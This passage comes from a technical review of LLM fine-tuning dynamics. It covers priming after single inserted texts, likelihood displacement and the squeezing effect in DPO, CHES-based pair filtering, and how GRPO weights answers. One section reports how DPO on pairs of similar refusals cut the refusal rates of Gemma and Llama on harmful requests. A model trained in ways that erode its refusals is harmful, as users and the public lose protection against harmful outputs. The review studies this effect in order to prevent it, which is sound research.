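The damage to known facts builds up over many epochs, but a single odd text can affect other answers much sooner. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,320 short texts into training, one per run, each ending in one of twelve keywords. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Sun and colleagues call this effect priming. They measure it by how many times more likely the keyword becomes after prompts that share its theme but are otherwise unrelated to the text. The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes.

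The probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training was the best predictor of priming. Priming was common when that probability was below about one in a thousand and rare above it. This pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, all from before 2025. It appeared after as few as three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart.

The size of the first push can't explain the threshold, because the push is already 0.999 when the keyword's probability is one in a thousand and barely larger when it is one in a hundred thousand. A less likely keyword does need a larger total change before the model learns it, and in PaLM 2 priming grew along with memorization of the text. But priming did not grow with memorization in Gemma and Llama, and Sun and colleagues say they still don't understand the mechanism.

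Raising the keyword's probability reduced priming. When the 48 texts that caused the most priming were rewritten so that intermediate phrases led up to the keyword and made it less surprising, median priming fell by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. The models still learned the original texts.

A priming score is a ratio, so a hundredfold increase can still leave a word very unlikely. Sun and colleagues found that models sampled the keyword more often when its score was higher, but their main results don't show how often a wrong answer replaced a correct one, which Kaplan and colleagues' accuracy figures do show.

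### Solving a problem before reciting its solution

A model can learn arbitrary facts only by memorizing them, but it can learn to solve reasoning problems by a method that also works on new ones. After enough epochs it may reproduce the training solutions word for word, and its accuracy on the training problems is then weak evidence of whether it has learned a general method or only memorized the solutions.

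*What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024) therefore measures accuracy on each training problem before the model has memorized its solution. A threshold $p$ determines when a solution counts as memorized. Suppose two models both reach perfect training accuracy, but one answered 70 per cent of the training problems correctly before memorization and the other 40 per cent. Their test accuracies should then be about 70 and 40 per cent, respectively.

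In the experiments, accuracy before memorization was close to test accuracy across models, tasks and training settings, which makes it useful for comparing training runs from their training data alone. The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the claim is only that it holds for some threshold $p$, which can be chosen to improve the fit. The result is also only a correlation, so it doesn't establish that memorizing a solution harms the method the model had before.

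### Which weights change, and when

Weights also change less as training goes on. In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B (released in 2023) with LoRA for seven epochs on book passages it had not seen. The average change per weight was largest in the first two epochs and shrank from epoch to epoch. The positions of the largest changes also became more stable.

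Zhang and colleagues' numbers give weaker support to their conclusion that the updates become concentrated in a few weights. They counted changes smaller than a fixed cutoff of 0.000001, and that count rises whenever all changes shrink, even if their distribution keeps the same shape. The 10 per cent of weights that changed most contributed a steady 26 to 27 per cent of the total change, close to the 26 per cent expected if the changes followed a bell curve centred on zero.

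Kaplan and colleagues tested what different layers do by freezing some of them. When they trained only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, the model learned the answer format but only 1 per cent of the unknown facts, and it kept 93 per cent accuracy on held-out facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, the model learned 94 per cent of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on held-out facts dropped to 78 per cent. Training all the weights gave almost the same result. A developer who wants only a new format can therefore avoid most of the loss of factual accuracy by training only the attention layers.

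Sun and colleagues found that discarding the largest 8 per cent of weight changes in PaLM 2 cut priming by a median of 96 per cent and left memorization of the inserted text largely intact. They came across this by accident and can't explain it.

An experiment on a tutoring model shows that SFT may need to change only a little of a network. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) wanted to improve lesson plans. Each plan had five activities, and each activity had five teaching choices with a short description of each choice. They built a metric that scored every choice separately against the learner's situation and averaged the scores, and used LoRA to train Qwen3-32B on 589 plans that maximized it. Because the learner's situation stayed fixed throughout a plan, the highest-scoring plan repeated the same choices in all five activities. The descriptions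 in the training plans came from a bank of 100 stock phrases.

The trained model made the same choices in every plan, including those for 200 learners who were not in the training data. On 30 training cases where the original plans had scored badly, the metric rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans had changed, fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Of the 750 descriptions in these plans, 748 were copied word for word from the phrase bank.

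The output layer, which produces the logits, accounted for between 75 and 93 per cent of the update, measured by the size of the weight changes. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that the model memorized surface text and that training hardly changed its internal computation. But the training data contained no descriptions tailored to a learner, so training rewarded copying the phrases. Many LoRA recipes also freeze the output layer, in which case the same data would have to change other weights.

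Results from more varied training data support a link between the data and where the model changes. When each example corrected only one type of choice and kept the rest of the original plan, the output layer's share of the change fell to 66–80 per cent for most versions and to 41 per cent for one. However, each version was trained only once, and the researchers have not yet removed parts of the update to find out which ones cause the repetition.

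## Why can preference training make the preferred answer less likely?

In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the training answers gained probability throughout SFT. When they trained the same models with DPO, the preferred answers gained a little at first and then lost probability, even as the gap between preferred and rejected answers kept widening. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers the loss but leaves the preferred answers with a lower average log-probability than before training.

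### The loss depends only on a gap

DPO compares the model with a frozen reference model, usually the model as SFT left it. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right],$$

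where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The margin $m$ is positive when the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference model does. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

The first gradient pushes the probability of the preferred answer up, as an SFT step would. The second is a negative gradient, which reverses an SFT step and pushes the probability of the rejected answer down. The factor in front multiplies both gradients, and it shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.05 at the start, when the model still equals the reference and $m = 0$. Once the preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 10 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 10, the margin is 2 and the factor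 is 0.012.

The margin is also 2 if the preferred answer has fallen by 10 units and the rejected answer by 30. The loss is 0.127 in both cases, so it can fall steadily while the preferred answer becomes less likely. This explains why DPO doesn't prevent displacement, but not why the preferred answer falls even though training constantly pushes it up.

### Pushing down an unlikely token

Ren and Sutherland attribute the fall to the negative gradient. A reversed SFT step of size 1 lowers the penalized token's logit by one minus its probability and raises each other token's logit by that token's probability. The table applies this to the four tokens from the earlier hand calculation.

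| Token | Before | After pushing down token 4 | After pushing down token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Pushing down token 4 lowers its probability by less than 0.01, yet token 1 gains 0.08. Nearly all of that gain comes from tokens 2 and 3, which the training step didn't target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Entropy here falls from 0.93 to 0.79. Pushing down token 1 instead moves much more probability, mostly to token 2, and entropy rises to 1.01.

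A small calculation shows when other tokens lose. Under softmax, a token gains probability if its logit rises by more than the weighted average. For a small step that pushes down token $y$, any other token $i$ therefore gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y.$$

When token 4 is penalized, the right-hand side is 0.45, and only token 1 exceeds it. When token 1 is penalized, the right-hand side is negative, and every other token gains. This threshold is high when the distribution has a sharp peak and the penalized token is unlikely. A pretrained model's distribution often has a sharp peak, because only a few of its many thousands of tokens make sense at a given position.

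Ren and Sutherland prove two parts of this for a classifier with fixed features and a trainable output layer. A negative gradient always makes the penalized class less likely and the most likely other class more likely. They describe the rest as trends. Likely classes tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, and the squeeze tends to be worse when the distribution is more sharply peaked or the penalized class is less likely. In a simulation with 50 classes, they penalized a class with a probability of about 0.00001. The top class gained, and all the others fell, including three that had been fairly likely. When they penalized the top class instead, those three gained and the rest barely changed.

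The squeeze can also persist, because a negative gradient approaches its maximum size as the penalized token's probability approaches zero, whereas the SFT gradient fades as the model learns the correct token. In DPO, only the factor $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$ shrinks the negative gradient, as $m$ grows. Reinforcement learning with GRPO also uses negative gradients, on sampled answers that score below their group's average.

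This is why Ren and Sutherland consider off-policy rejected answers, which probably have low probability under the model, the harmful case. SFT on the preferred answers can worsen the problem, since it sharpens the model's predictions and eventually lowers the probability of the rejected answers. When Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after one and after ten epochs of SFT, log-probabilities fell faster after ten.

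### Where the probability went

To test this in language models, Ren and Sutherland tracked the same kinds of text during DPO as during SFT. The probability of the rejected answer fell faster than that of its paraphrases, while the preferred answer's probability fell more slowly than that of its paraphrases. Paraphrases of preferred answers also fell more slowly than paraphrases of rejected ones. These orderings fit the one-step formula, in which each push also affects similar texts through the kernel. But every text in the probe set eventually lost probability, including random English sentences and answers to other questions.

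The missing probability went to the model's most likely tokens. At each position of the preferred answer, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the answer's earlier tokens and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. Summed over the answer, this greedy log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs of DPO, a larger rise than SFT had produced for the preferred answer (from −130 to −90).

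The greedy score supports squeezing but doesn't fully establish it. The score uses whichever token is most likely at the time of measurement, so it rises whenever the model becomes more confident in anything. It therefore shows that predictions became much sharper while the preferred answers lost probability, but not that the gains went to the tokens that were most likely before training. Ren and Sutherland also suggest that the sharpening explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

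### Teaching the rejected answers first

If unlikely rejected answers cause the squeeze, making those answers more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by adding the rejected answers to the SFT data. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B for two epochs with and without these additions, then ran the same DPO on both models. In the model trained with the additions, the tracked texts lost probability more slowly during DPO, and the greedy log-probability ended lower.

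Two older language models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, then judged answers to about 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often they chose the answer from the version whose SFT data included rejected answers.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the version trained on worse answers was slightly worse, as one would expect. After four epochs of DPO, both judges clearly preferred it, though its win rate after two epochs with Claude as judge, 51.5 per cent, is within sampling error of a tie. The remedy also doubled the number of SFT examples, so some of the gain may come from extra training on dialogue. The comparison left out degenerate answers, such as endless repetitions, which Ren and Sutherland say were less common with the remedy, so the win rates may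 understate its benefit.

### When the two pushes cancel

The squeezing calculation omits the upward push on the preferred answer, and including it changes the result. Suppose token 2 is preferred and token 4 rejected, at the same position after the same text. The probability terms in the two pushes then cancel. If we ignore the factor DPO applies to both pushes, the logit of token 2 rises by 1, that of token 4 falls by 1, and the other two don't change. The new probabilities of tokens 1 to 4 are 0.40, 0.54, 0.06 and 0.002, so the preferred token becomes more likely, while token 1, previously the most likely, becomes less so.

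So in the classifier for which Ren and Sutherland proved squeezing, a complete DPO step at a single position can't lower the preferred answer's probability. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) concedes the cancellation but argues that it mostly disappears in longer answers. The two answers share a context only until they diverge. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't", the model then predicts the next word from different texts, so the upward push in one context no longer offsets the downward push in the other.

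Ren tested this with a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it, using fixed random features. Training only on positive sequences made its predictions flatter. Adding equally strong negative gradients on other random sequences made the predictions more peaked. This shows that paired positive and negative gradients can still cause squeezing when their contexts differ. The amount of squeezing in a real language model depends on how strongly one context affects the other, which can't be measured with random features.

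### Answers that are too similar

Razin and colleagues found displacement even where Ren's reply doesn't apply. They gave models a statement and trained them to agree or disagree in a single token. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt, so the preferred and dispreferred tokens had the same context. The table gives the probability of the preferred token before DPO and after its largest fall, averaged over ten prompts.

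| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |

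In the first row, displacement was nearly total but harmless, because the model still agreed with the statement. In the last row, training a model to say "No" made "Yes" more likely. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The effect occurs even with a single prompt and one-token answers, so it doesn't require long answers or conflicting training examples. It also occurred in models that had not undergone SFT.

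One explanation is that training changes the model's hidden features as well as its output layer. A model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and the token's unembedding vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector towards the preferred token's unembedding and away from the rejected token's. If the two unembeddings are similar, their shared part cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with what makes the preferred answer right.

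For example, suppose the first coordinate of an unembedding is positive for agreement and negative for disagreement. Let "No" be (−2, 0), "Never" (−3, −1) and "Yes" (2, 0). The hidden vector moves along the difference between "No" and "Never", which is (1, 1). This lowers the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, so the gap widens as intended. But it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 2. The output layer also changes, which raises the logit of "No", so the net effect on "No" depends on which change is larger.

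For longer answers, Razin and colleagues propose a score that estimates the risk from each training pair. Their centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden vectors at all positions of the preferred and rejected answers. If $H^+$ is (3, 1), a rejected answer with the sum (4, 2) scores 14 − 10 = 4, and one with (1, −2) scores 1 − 10 = −9. A higher score predicts more displacement.

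The score is closely related to the eNTK. For the weights of the output layer, the kernel between two positions reduces to the inner product of their hidden vectors. The first term of CHES therefore sums how strongly the downward push on the rejected answer affects the preferred one, and the second sums how strongly the upward push on the preferred answer affects that same answer. This interpretation assumes that each pair of positions counts equally. The exact weights depend on the model's predictions, but Razin and colleagues found that they were mostly positive.

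To test the score, they took five sets of 512 preference pairs, ranging from the lowest to the highest CHES scores in a dataset, and ran DPO on each set separately. On the UltraFeedback dataset, each set with a higher score had more displacement, and in the lowest-scoring sets, preferred answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted displacement. But pairs with high scores often had longer rejected answers, because nearly all the inner products were positive and longer answers add more of them. Length may therefore explain part of the score's success.

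### Training for refusals and getting fewer

Razin and colleagues studied displacement in safety training, where it is easy to classify. For each request, they sampled two answers from Gemma-2B-IT and two from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, models that already refused most harmful requests. They ranked refusals above answers that complied, and used a reward model to choose when both answers were of the same kind. They then ran DPO on these pairs, with no data that rewarded helpfulness.

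After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and Llama's fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Refusals fell by similar amounts on test requests. For over 70 per cent of the requests, both sampled answers had been refusals, so training taught the model to prefer one refusal over a very similar one, much like preferring "No" over "Never", and some of the probability moved to compliant answers.

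Pairs of the same kind also had the highest length-adjusted CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusals fell again. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answer to the DPO loss also prevented refusals from falling, though it raised them less than filtering did.

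Most pairs in the filtered data had one refusal and one compliant answer, which is what a developer would want to train on anyway. Dropping pairs in which both answers are refusals or both are compliant might achieve much of the benefit without using hidden vectors. CHES would be more useful for general chat data, where answers have no refusal or compliance labels.

### How the remedies compare

On-policy pairs address the squeezing effect most directly, because a rejected answer sampled from the model is unlikely to consist of improbable tokens. In the four-token example, they replace the push on token 4 with a push on token 1. Ren and Sutherland cite earlier comparisons in which on-policy preference tuning often worked better, but they didn't track its dynamics themselves because the training answers change each round. The refusal experiment shows that this remedy has limits. Its pairs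 were sampled from the models being trained, although only before training began, and sampling from a model that usually refuses produced many pairs of similar refusals.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes the optimizer and leaves the data as it is. It adapts sharpness-aware minimization, which nudges the weights in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss is less sharply curved. The full method nearly doubles training time, while the paper's version nudges only the output layer and adds 2 to 3 per cent.

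They analyse the same fixed-feature classifier as Ren and Sutherland and treat each push separately. In this classifier, a negative gradient makes the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. The nudge slows that growth if it has the right sign. In runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the preferred answers became more likely and the greedy answers stopped gaining probability.

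The gains in quality are less consistent. With a nudge size of 0.0001, the method raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate over the SFT model, as judged by GPT-5-mini, from 84.2 to 89.6 per cent on summaries, but only from 70.5 to 72.3 per cent on dialogue. With nudges ten times larger or smaller, the win rate on dialogue was lower than plain DPO's. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the 2023 model Mistral-7B's score rose from 19.0 to 23.1.

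Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT.

| Training | Refusals on training requests | Refusals on test requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with output-layer nudge | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO after CHES filtering | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Plain DPO lowered refusals on the training requests by 3.5 points in Luo and colleagues' experiment, compared with almost 26 in Razin and colleagues' experiment with the same model. Luo and colleagues trained for one epoch, and refusals rose when they discarded only half of the pairs. The size of the drop evidently depends on the training settings as well as the data. The percentages in the last column are based on 65 test requests, so the nudge alone produced three more refusals than plain DPO. The combination produced eleven more, which is harder to attribute to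 chance.

Another approach weakens the push on rejected answers that are already very unlikely. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, do this for a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and describes them. They multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right),$$

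where $\bar\ell$ is the answer's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ sets what counts as too unlikely, and $\tau$ sets how gradually the weight changes. With a floor of −3 and $\tau = 0.5$, a rejected answer that averages −5 gets a weight of 0.02, while one that averages −1 gets 0.98. Before this stage, they run a modified form of SFT that also uses rejected answers.

On a standard captioning test, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 142.6 on CIDEr with the full recipe, against 136.5 with SFT and 136.9 with plain DPO. CIDEr measures how closely captions match those written by people. The abstract attributes the gain mainly to the adaptive weight, but the paper's ablation doesn't support that. With a fixed weight, the score was still 141.5. The modified SFT alone reached 140.7, which accounts for most of the gain.

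It is also unclear why that first stage helps. Zhang and colleagues describe it as keeping rejected answers from becoming too unlikely, yet their formula penalizes the model when those answers become too likely. Another ablation gives better evidence against using easy rejected answers. When the second stage included the easiest ones, the score fell to 137.4, lower than with no preference tuning. But if the adaptive weight had removed those answers' influence, including them should have made little difference.

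Weakening easy negatives probably won't fix the refusal problem, because a refusal sampled from a model that usually refuses would keep nearly its full weight. Choosing distinct pairs doesn't guarantee that the rejected answers are likely under the model either, so a training recipe may need to address both problems.

### When displacement harms the output

A model doesn't necessarily get worse when one answer becomes less likely. Most open-ended questions have many good answers, and a user won't notice if the model switches from one to another. In Ren and Sutherland's baseline, DPO made the preferred answers less likely, but after four epochs the two judges still preferred the model's output to the SFT model's in 67 and 64 per cent of comparisons. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved instruction following, which suggests that much displacement is harmless. Off-policy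 pairs also worked at scale for Olmo 3, perhaps because its preferred and rejected answers differed clearly in quality.

The risk is greater when a small change in wording reverses the meaning, as with yes and no, or when the preferred and rejected answers share the property that training should reinforce, as with two refusals. Long training can also do harm by sharpening the model's predictions. With Ren and Sutherland's modified recipe, both judges preferred the model after four epochs of DPO to the model after six, although Claude preferred it in only 53 per cent of comparisons.

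Neither the DPO loss nor the log-probability of the preferred answer shows whether displacement is benign or catastrophic. In the single-token tests, the probability of "Yes" fell to 0.03 and the model still agreed, while the probability of "Sure" fell only to 0.39 and "No" became more likely. Developers have to sample answers during training and read them to find out which ones have gained probability.

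## Which sampled answers drive a reinforcement-learning update?

In RL, each update raises or lowers a sampled answer's probability according to how far its reward is above or below the average for its prompt. If all of a prompt's answers earn the same reward, that prompt contributes nothing to the update. Each change is an SFT step on the sampled answer or the reverse of one, so the side effects seen in SFT and DPO can also occur in RL.

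### The policy gradient

SFT moves the weights along $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ for an answer $y$ that someone supplied. RL has no supplied answer. It tries to raise the average reward of the model's own answers, $J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)$. The reward of a given answer doesn't depend on the weights, so only $\pi$ has a gradient, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

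To estimate the policy gradient, a program samples a few answers, computes the SFT gradient for each one, and multiplies that gradient by the answer's reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, this is SFT on the sampled answers that are right.

Most methods first subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, such as the average reward on that prompt. This makes individual updates less noisy without changing the expected gradient, because probabilities sum to one and so $\mathbb{E}[\,b\,\nabla \log \pi\,] = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi = 0$. Without a baseline, a prompt that the model always solves would still produce large gradients for whichever answers were sampled. Subtracting the baseline also gives wrong answers negative weights, so each produces a negative gradient like that of a rejected answer in DPO.

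### A group of eight answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. The older method PPO trains a second model to predict the reward. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, GRPO gives every token of answer $i$ the same signed weight, called the advantage:

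$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The weights of the two correct answers equal those of the six wrong ones in total size.

For a success rate $p$, the weights are $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Averaging their absolute values over the group gives $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

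| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer | Mean absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.87 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore gets a large weight. Within a group, though, all correct answers get the same weight, and so do all wrong ones. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) treats this as a flaw, because a wrong answer that the model is very likely to produce is a bigger problem than one it would rarely repeat. Its alternative, ConSPO, gives more weight to likely wrong answers and to correct answers that are barely more likely than those. On seven maths tests with a small distilled DeepSeek model, ConSPO averaged 44.4,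 against 40.0 for GRPO and 42.8 for the best of six other variants. ConSPO also changes how it scores answers and adds a margin, so these averages don't show how much of the gain comes from the new weights.

Versions of GRPO also differ in how they weight answers of different lengths. If the loss averages over the tokens of each answer first, a token in a 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. If the loss averages over all tokens in the group, every token gets the same weight, so long answers count for more.

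### What clipping does

To correct for changes in the weights since sampling, GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio $\gamma$ of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. It clips this ratio to limit how far one batch can move a token:

$$\min\big(\gamma A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\gamma,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big).$$

For a positive advantage, the clipped objective equals $A \min(\gamma, 1+\varepsilon)$, which stops changing once the ratio $\gamma$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$. For a negative advantage, it equals $A \max(\gamma, 1-\varepsilon)$, which stops changing once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.50 when it was sampled. If the token is in a correct answer, it contributes no gradient once its probability exceeds 0.60. If it is in a wrong answer, it contributes none once its probability falls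 below 0.40. In the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

Clipping stops the direct push on a sampled token, but not the indirect effects of pushes on other tokens. It also applies only when the token's probability has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours. If other updates make a token in a wrong answer three times as likely, GRPO pushes it down three times as hard, and this multiplier has no upper limit.

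### Groups that teach nothing

When all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This happens often with very easy or very hard problems. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, all eight answers will be wrong in 92 per cent of groups ($0.99^8$). Developers therefore choose problems by difficulty, as they did for Olmo 3.

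The problem is older than GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, showed that the expected gradient for a prompt nearly vanishes when the rewards of the model's answers barely vary, even if those answers are mostly bad. A simple version of the argument applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the policy gradient with the average reward as its baseline:

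$$\lVert \nabla J \rVert \le \sigma \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}.$$

A model that almost always fails has a small $\sigma$, so it gets little signal where it has most to learn. Dividing by $\sigma$, as GRPO does, only partly fixes this. It replaces a factor of $p(1-p)$ in the expected update with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the new factor is about ten times larger but still only about 0.1. No rescaling helps a group with no successes.

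### How the success rate climbs

When some answers succeed, repeated updates should make success more common. Mroueh (2025) proved that GRPO with a KL penalty has a stable success rate above that of the reference model, which he calls success amplification. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) builds on this proof.

A short derivation shows where the gain comes from, assuming a model that can take on any distribution over answers. In each round, the trainer computes advantages from the current success rate $p$, then finds the distribution that maximizes the average advantage minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{A/\beta}$ and rescales. Since right and wrong answers differ in advantage by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the new odds of success are

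$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right).$$

The exponential is always greater than 1, so the success rate after every round is higher than the reference model's, unless the reference model's rate is zero. With a reference rate of 0.25 and $\beta = 2$, the success rate rises to 0.51, then settles at 0.48. With $\beta = 1$, it settles at 0.81.

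Penalties used in practice are far weaker. Ghosh and colleagues used $\beta = 0.005$, for which the formula predicts almost perfect success on any problem the reference model can solve at all. If a real run levels off at a lower success rate, the cause must be something the derivation omits, such as a limited number of steps or weights shared between prompts.

Ghosh and colleagues model the path to the plateau as well as its height. They assume that one number, the average reward, describes the whole model, and treat its distance $e$ from the plateau like the position of a damped spring:

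$$M\ddot{e} + C\dot{e} + Ke = \text{noise}.$$

The optimizer's momentum supplies the mass $M$. Sampling from an outdated copy of the model reduces the damping $C$, because the updates then respond to where the model was some steps ago. The group size affects only the noise. The model therefore predicts that the average reward curve is the same for small and large groups, and that training becomes unstable if

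$$K \eta\, T > 1 - \mu_m,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $T$ the number of steps between refreshes of the sampling copy, and $\mu_m$ the momentum coefficient.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the predictions by training three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using groups of 4 and 16 sampled answers. The curve for a spring that just avoids oscillating explained at least 91 per cent of the variance in training reward. This curve starts slowly, rises rapidly and then levels off, and the level it reached was about the same for both group sizes. With groups of 4, most fits to held-out results explained only 55 to 69 per cent of the variance, which the researchers attribute to sparse measurements.

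These fits only weakly test the spring model. Each curve has three fitted parameters (its start, plateau and speed), so a good fit confirms the S-shape but doesn't show that spring-like dynamics cause it. Under the theory, the small learning rate puts these runs in the heavily damped regime, where the effect of momentum fades almost at once and reward should rise fastest at the start. The observed slow start may simply come from the weak signal at low success rates.

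The stability threshold has been checked only in a toy model that chooses among eight fixed answers. With $K = 0.12$, $\eta = 0.30$ and $\mu_m = 0.80$, the formula gives a threshold of 0.2/0.036, or about 5.6 steps between refreshes. Less frequent refreshes made the toy model overshoot and oscillate, and for small learning rates the observed threshold was close to the predicted one. But the oscillations stayed bounded, whereas the linear theory predicts that they grow without limit.

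### How much do wrong answers contribute?

Correct and wrong answers have equal total weight in GRPO, but they don't contribute equally to the expected update. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the average SFT gradients on the model's correct and wrong answers. The average gradient over all its answers is zero, so

$$p\, g_+ + (1-p)\, g_- = 0.$$

The average gradients of correct and wrong answers point in opposite directions, so pushing wrong answers down has the same expected direction as pushing correct answers up. After weighting, correct answers supply a share of $1-p$ of the expected update and wrong answers a share of $p$, where $p$ is the success rate. At a success rate of 25 per cent, correct answers supply three quarters. When most answers are wrong, their average gradient is close to the overall average of zero, so their gradients mostly cancel. On easy problems, where $p$ is high, wrong answers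 supply most of the expected update.

This result leaves out clipping and length effects, but it makes it less surprising that wrong answers alone can train a model, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu et al., 2025) found. The model sampled these answers itself, so penalizing them mostly makes likely tokens less likely, which tends to spread probability over alternatives instead of squeezing it.

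*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with a method by Zhu and colleagues that keeps correct answers but gives them less weight. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.6 per cent accuracy on six maths tests when trained with Zhu's method and 43.8 per cent with GRPO. But on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, the model trained with Zhu's method got at least one of 32 sampled answers right for 58 per cent of problems, compared with 51 per cent for GRPO. With a second, smaller model, that advantage shrank to about one percentage point.

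### Correct answers that barely gain

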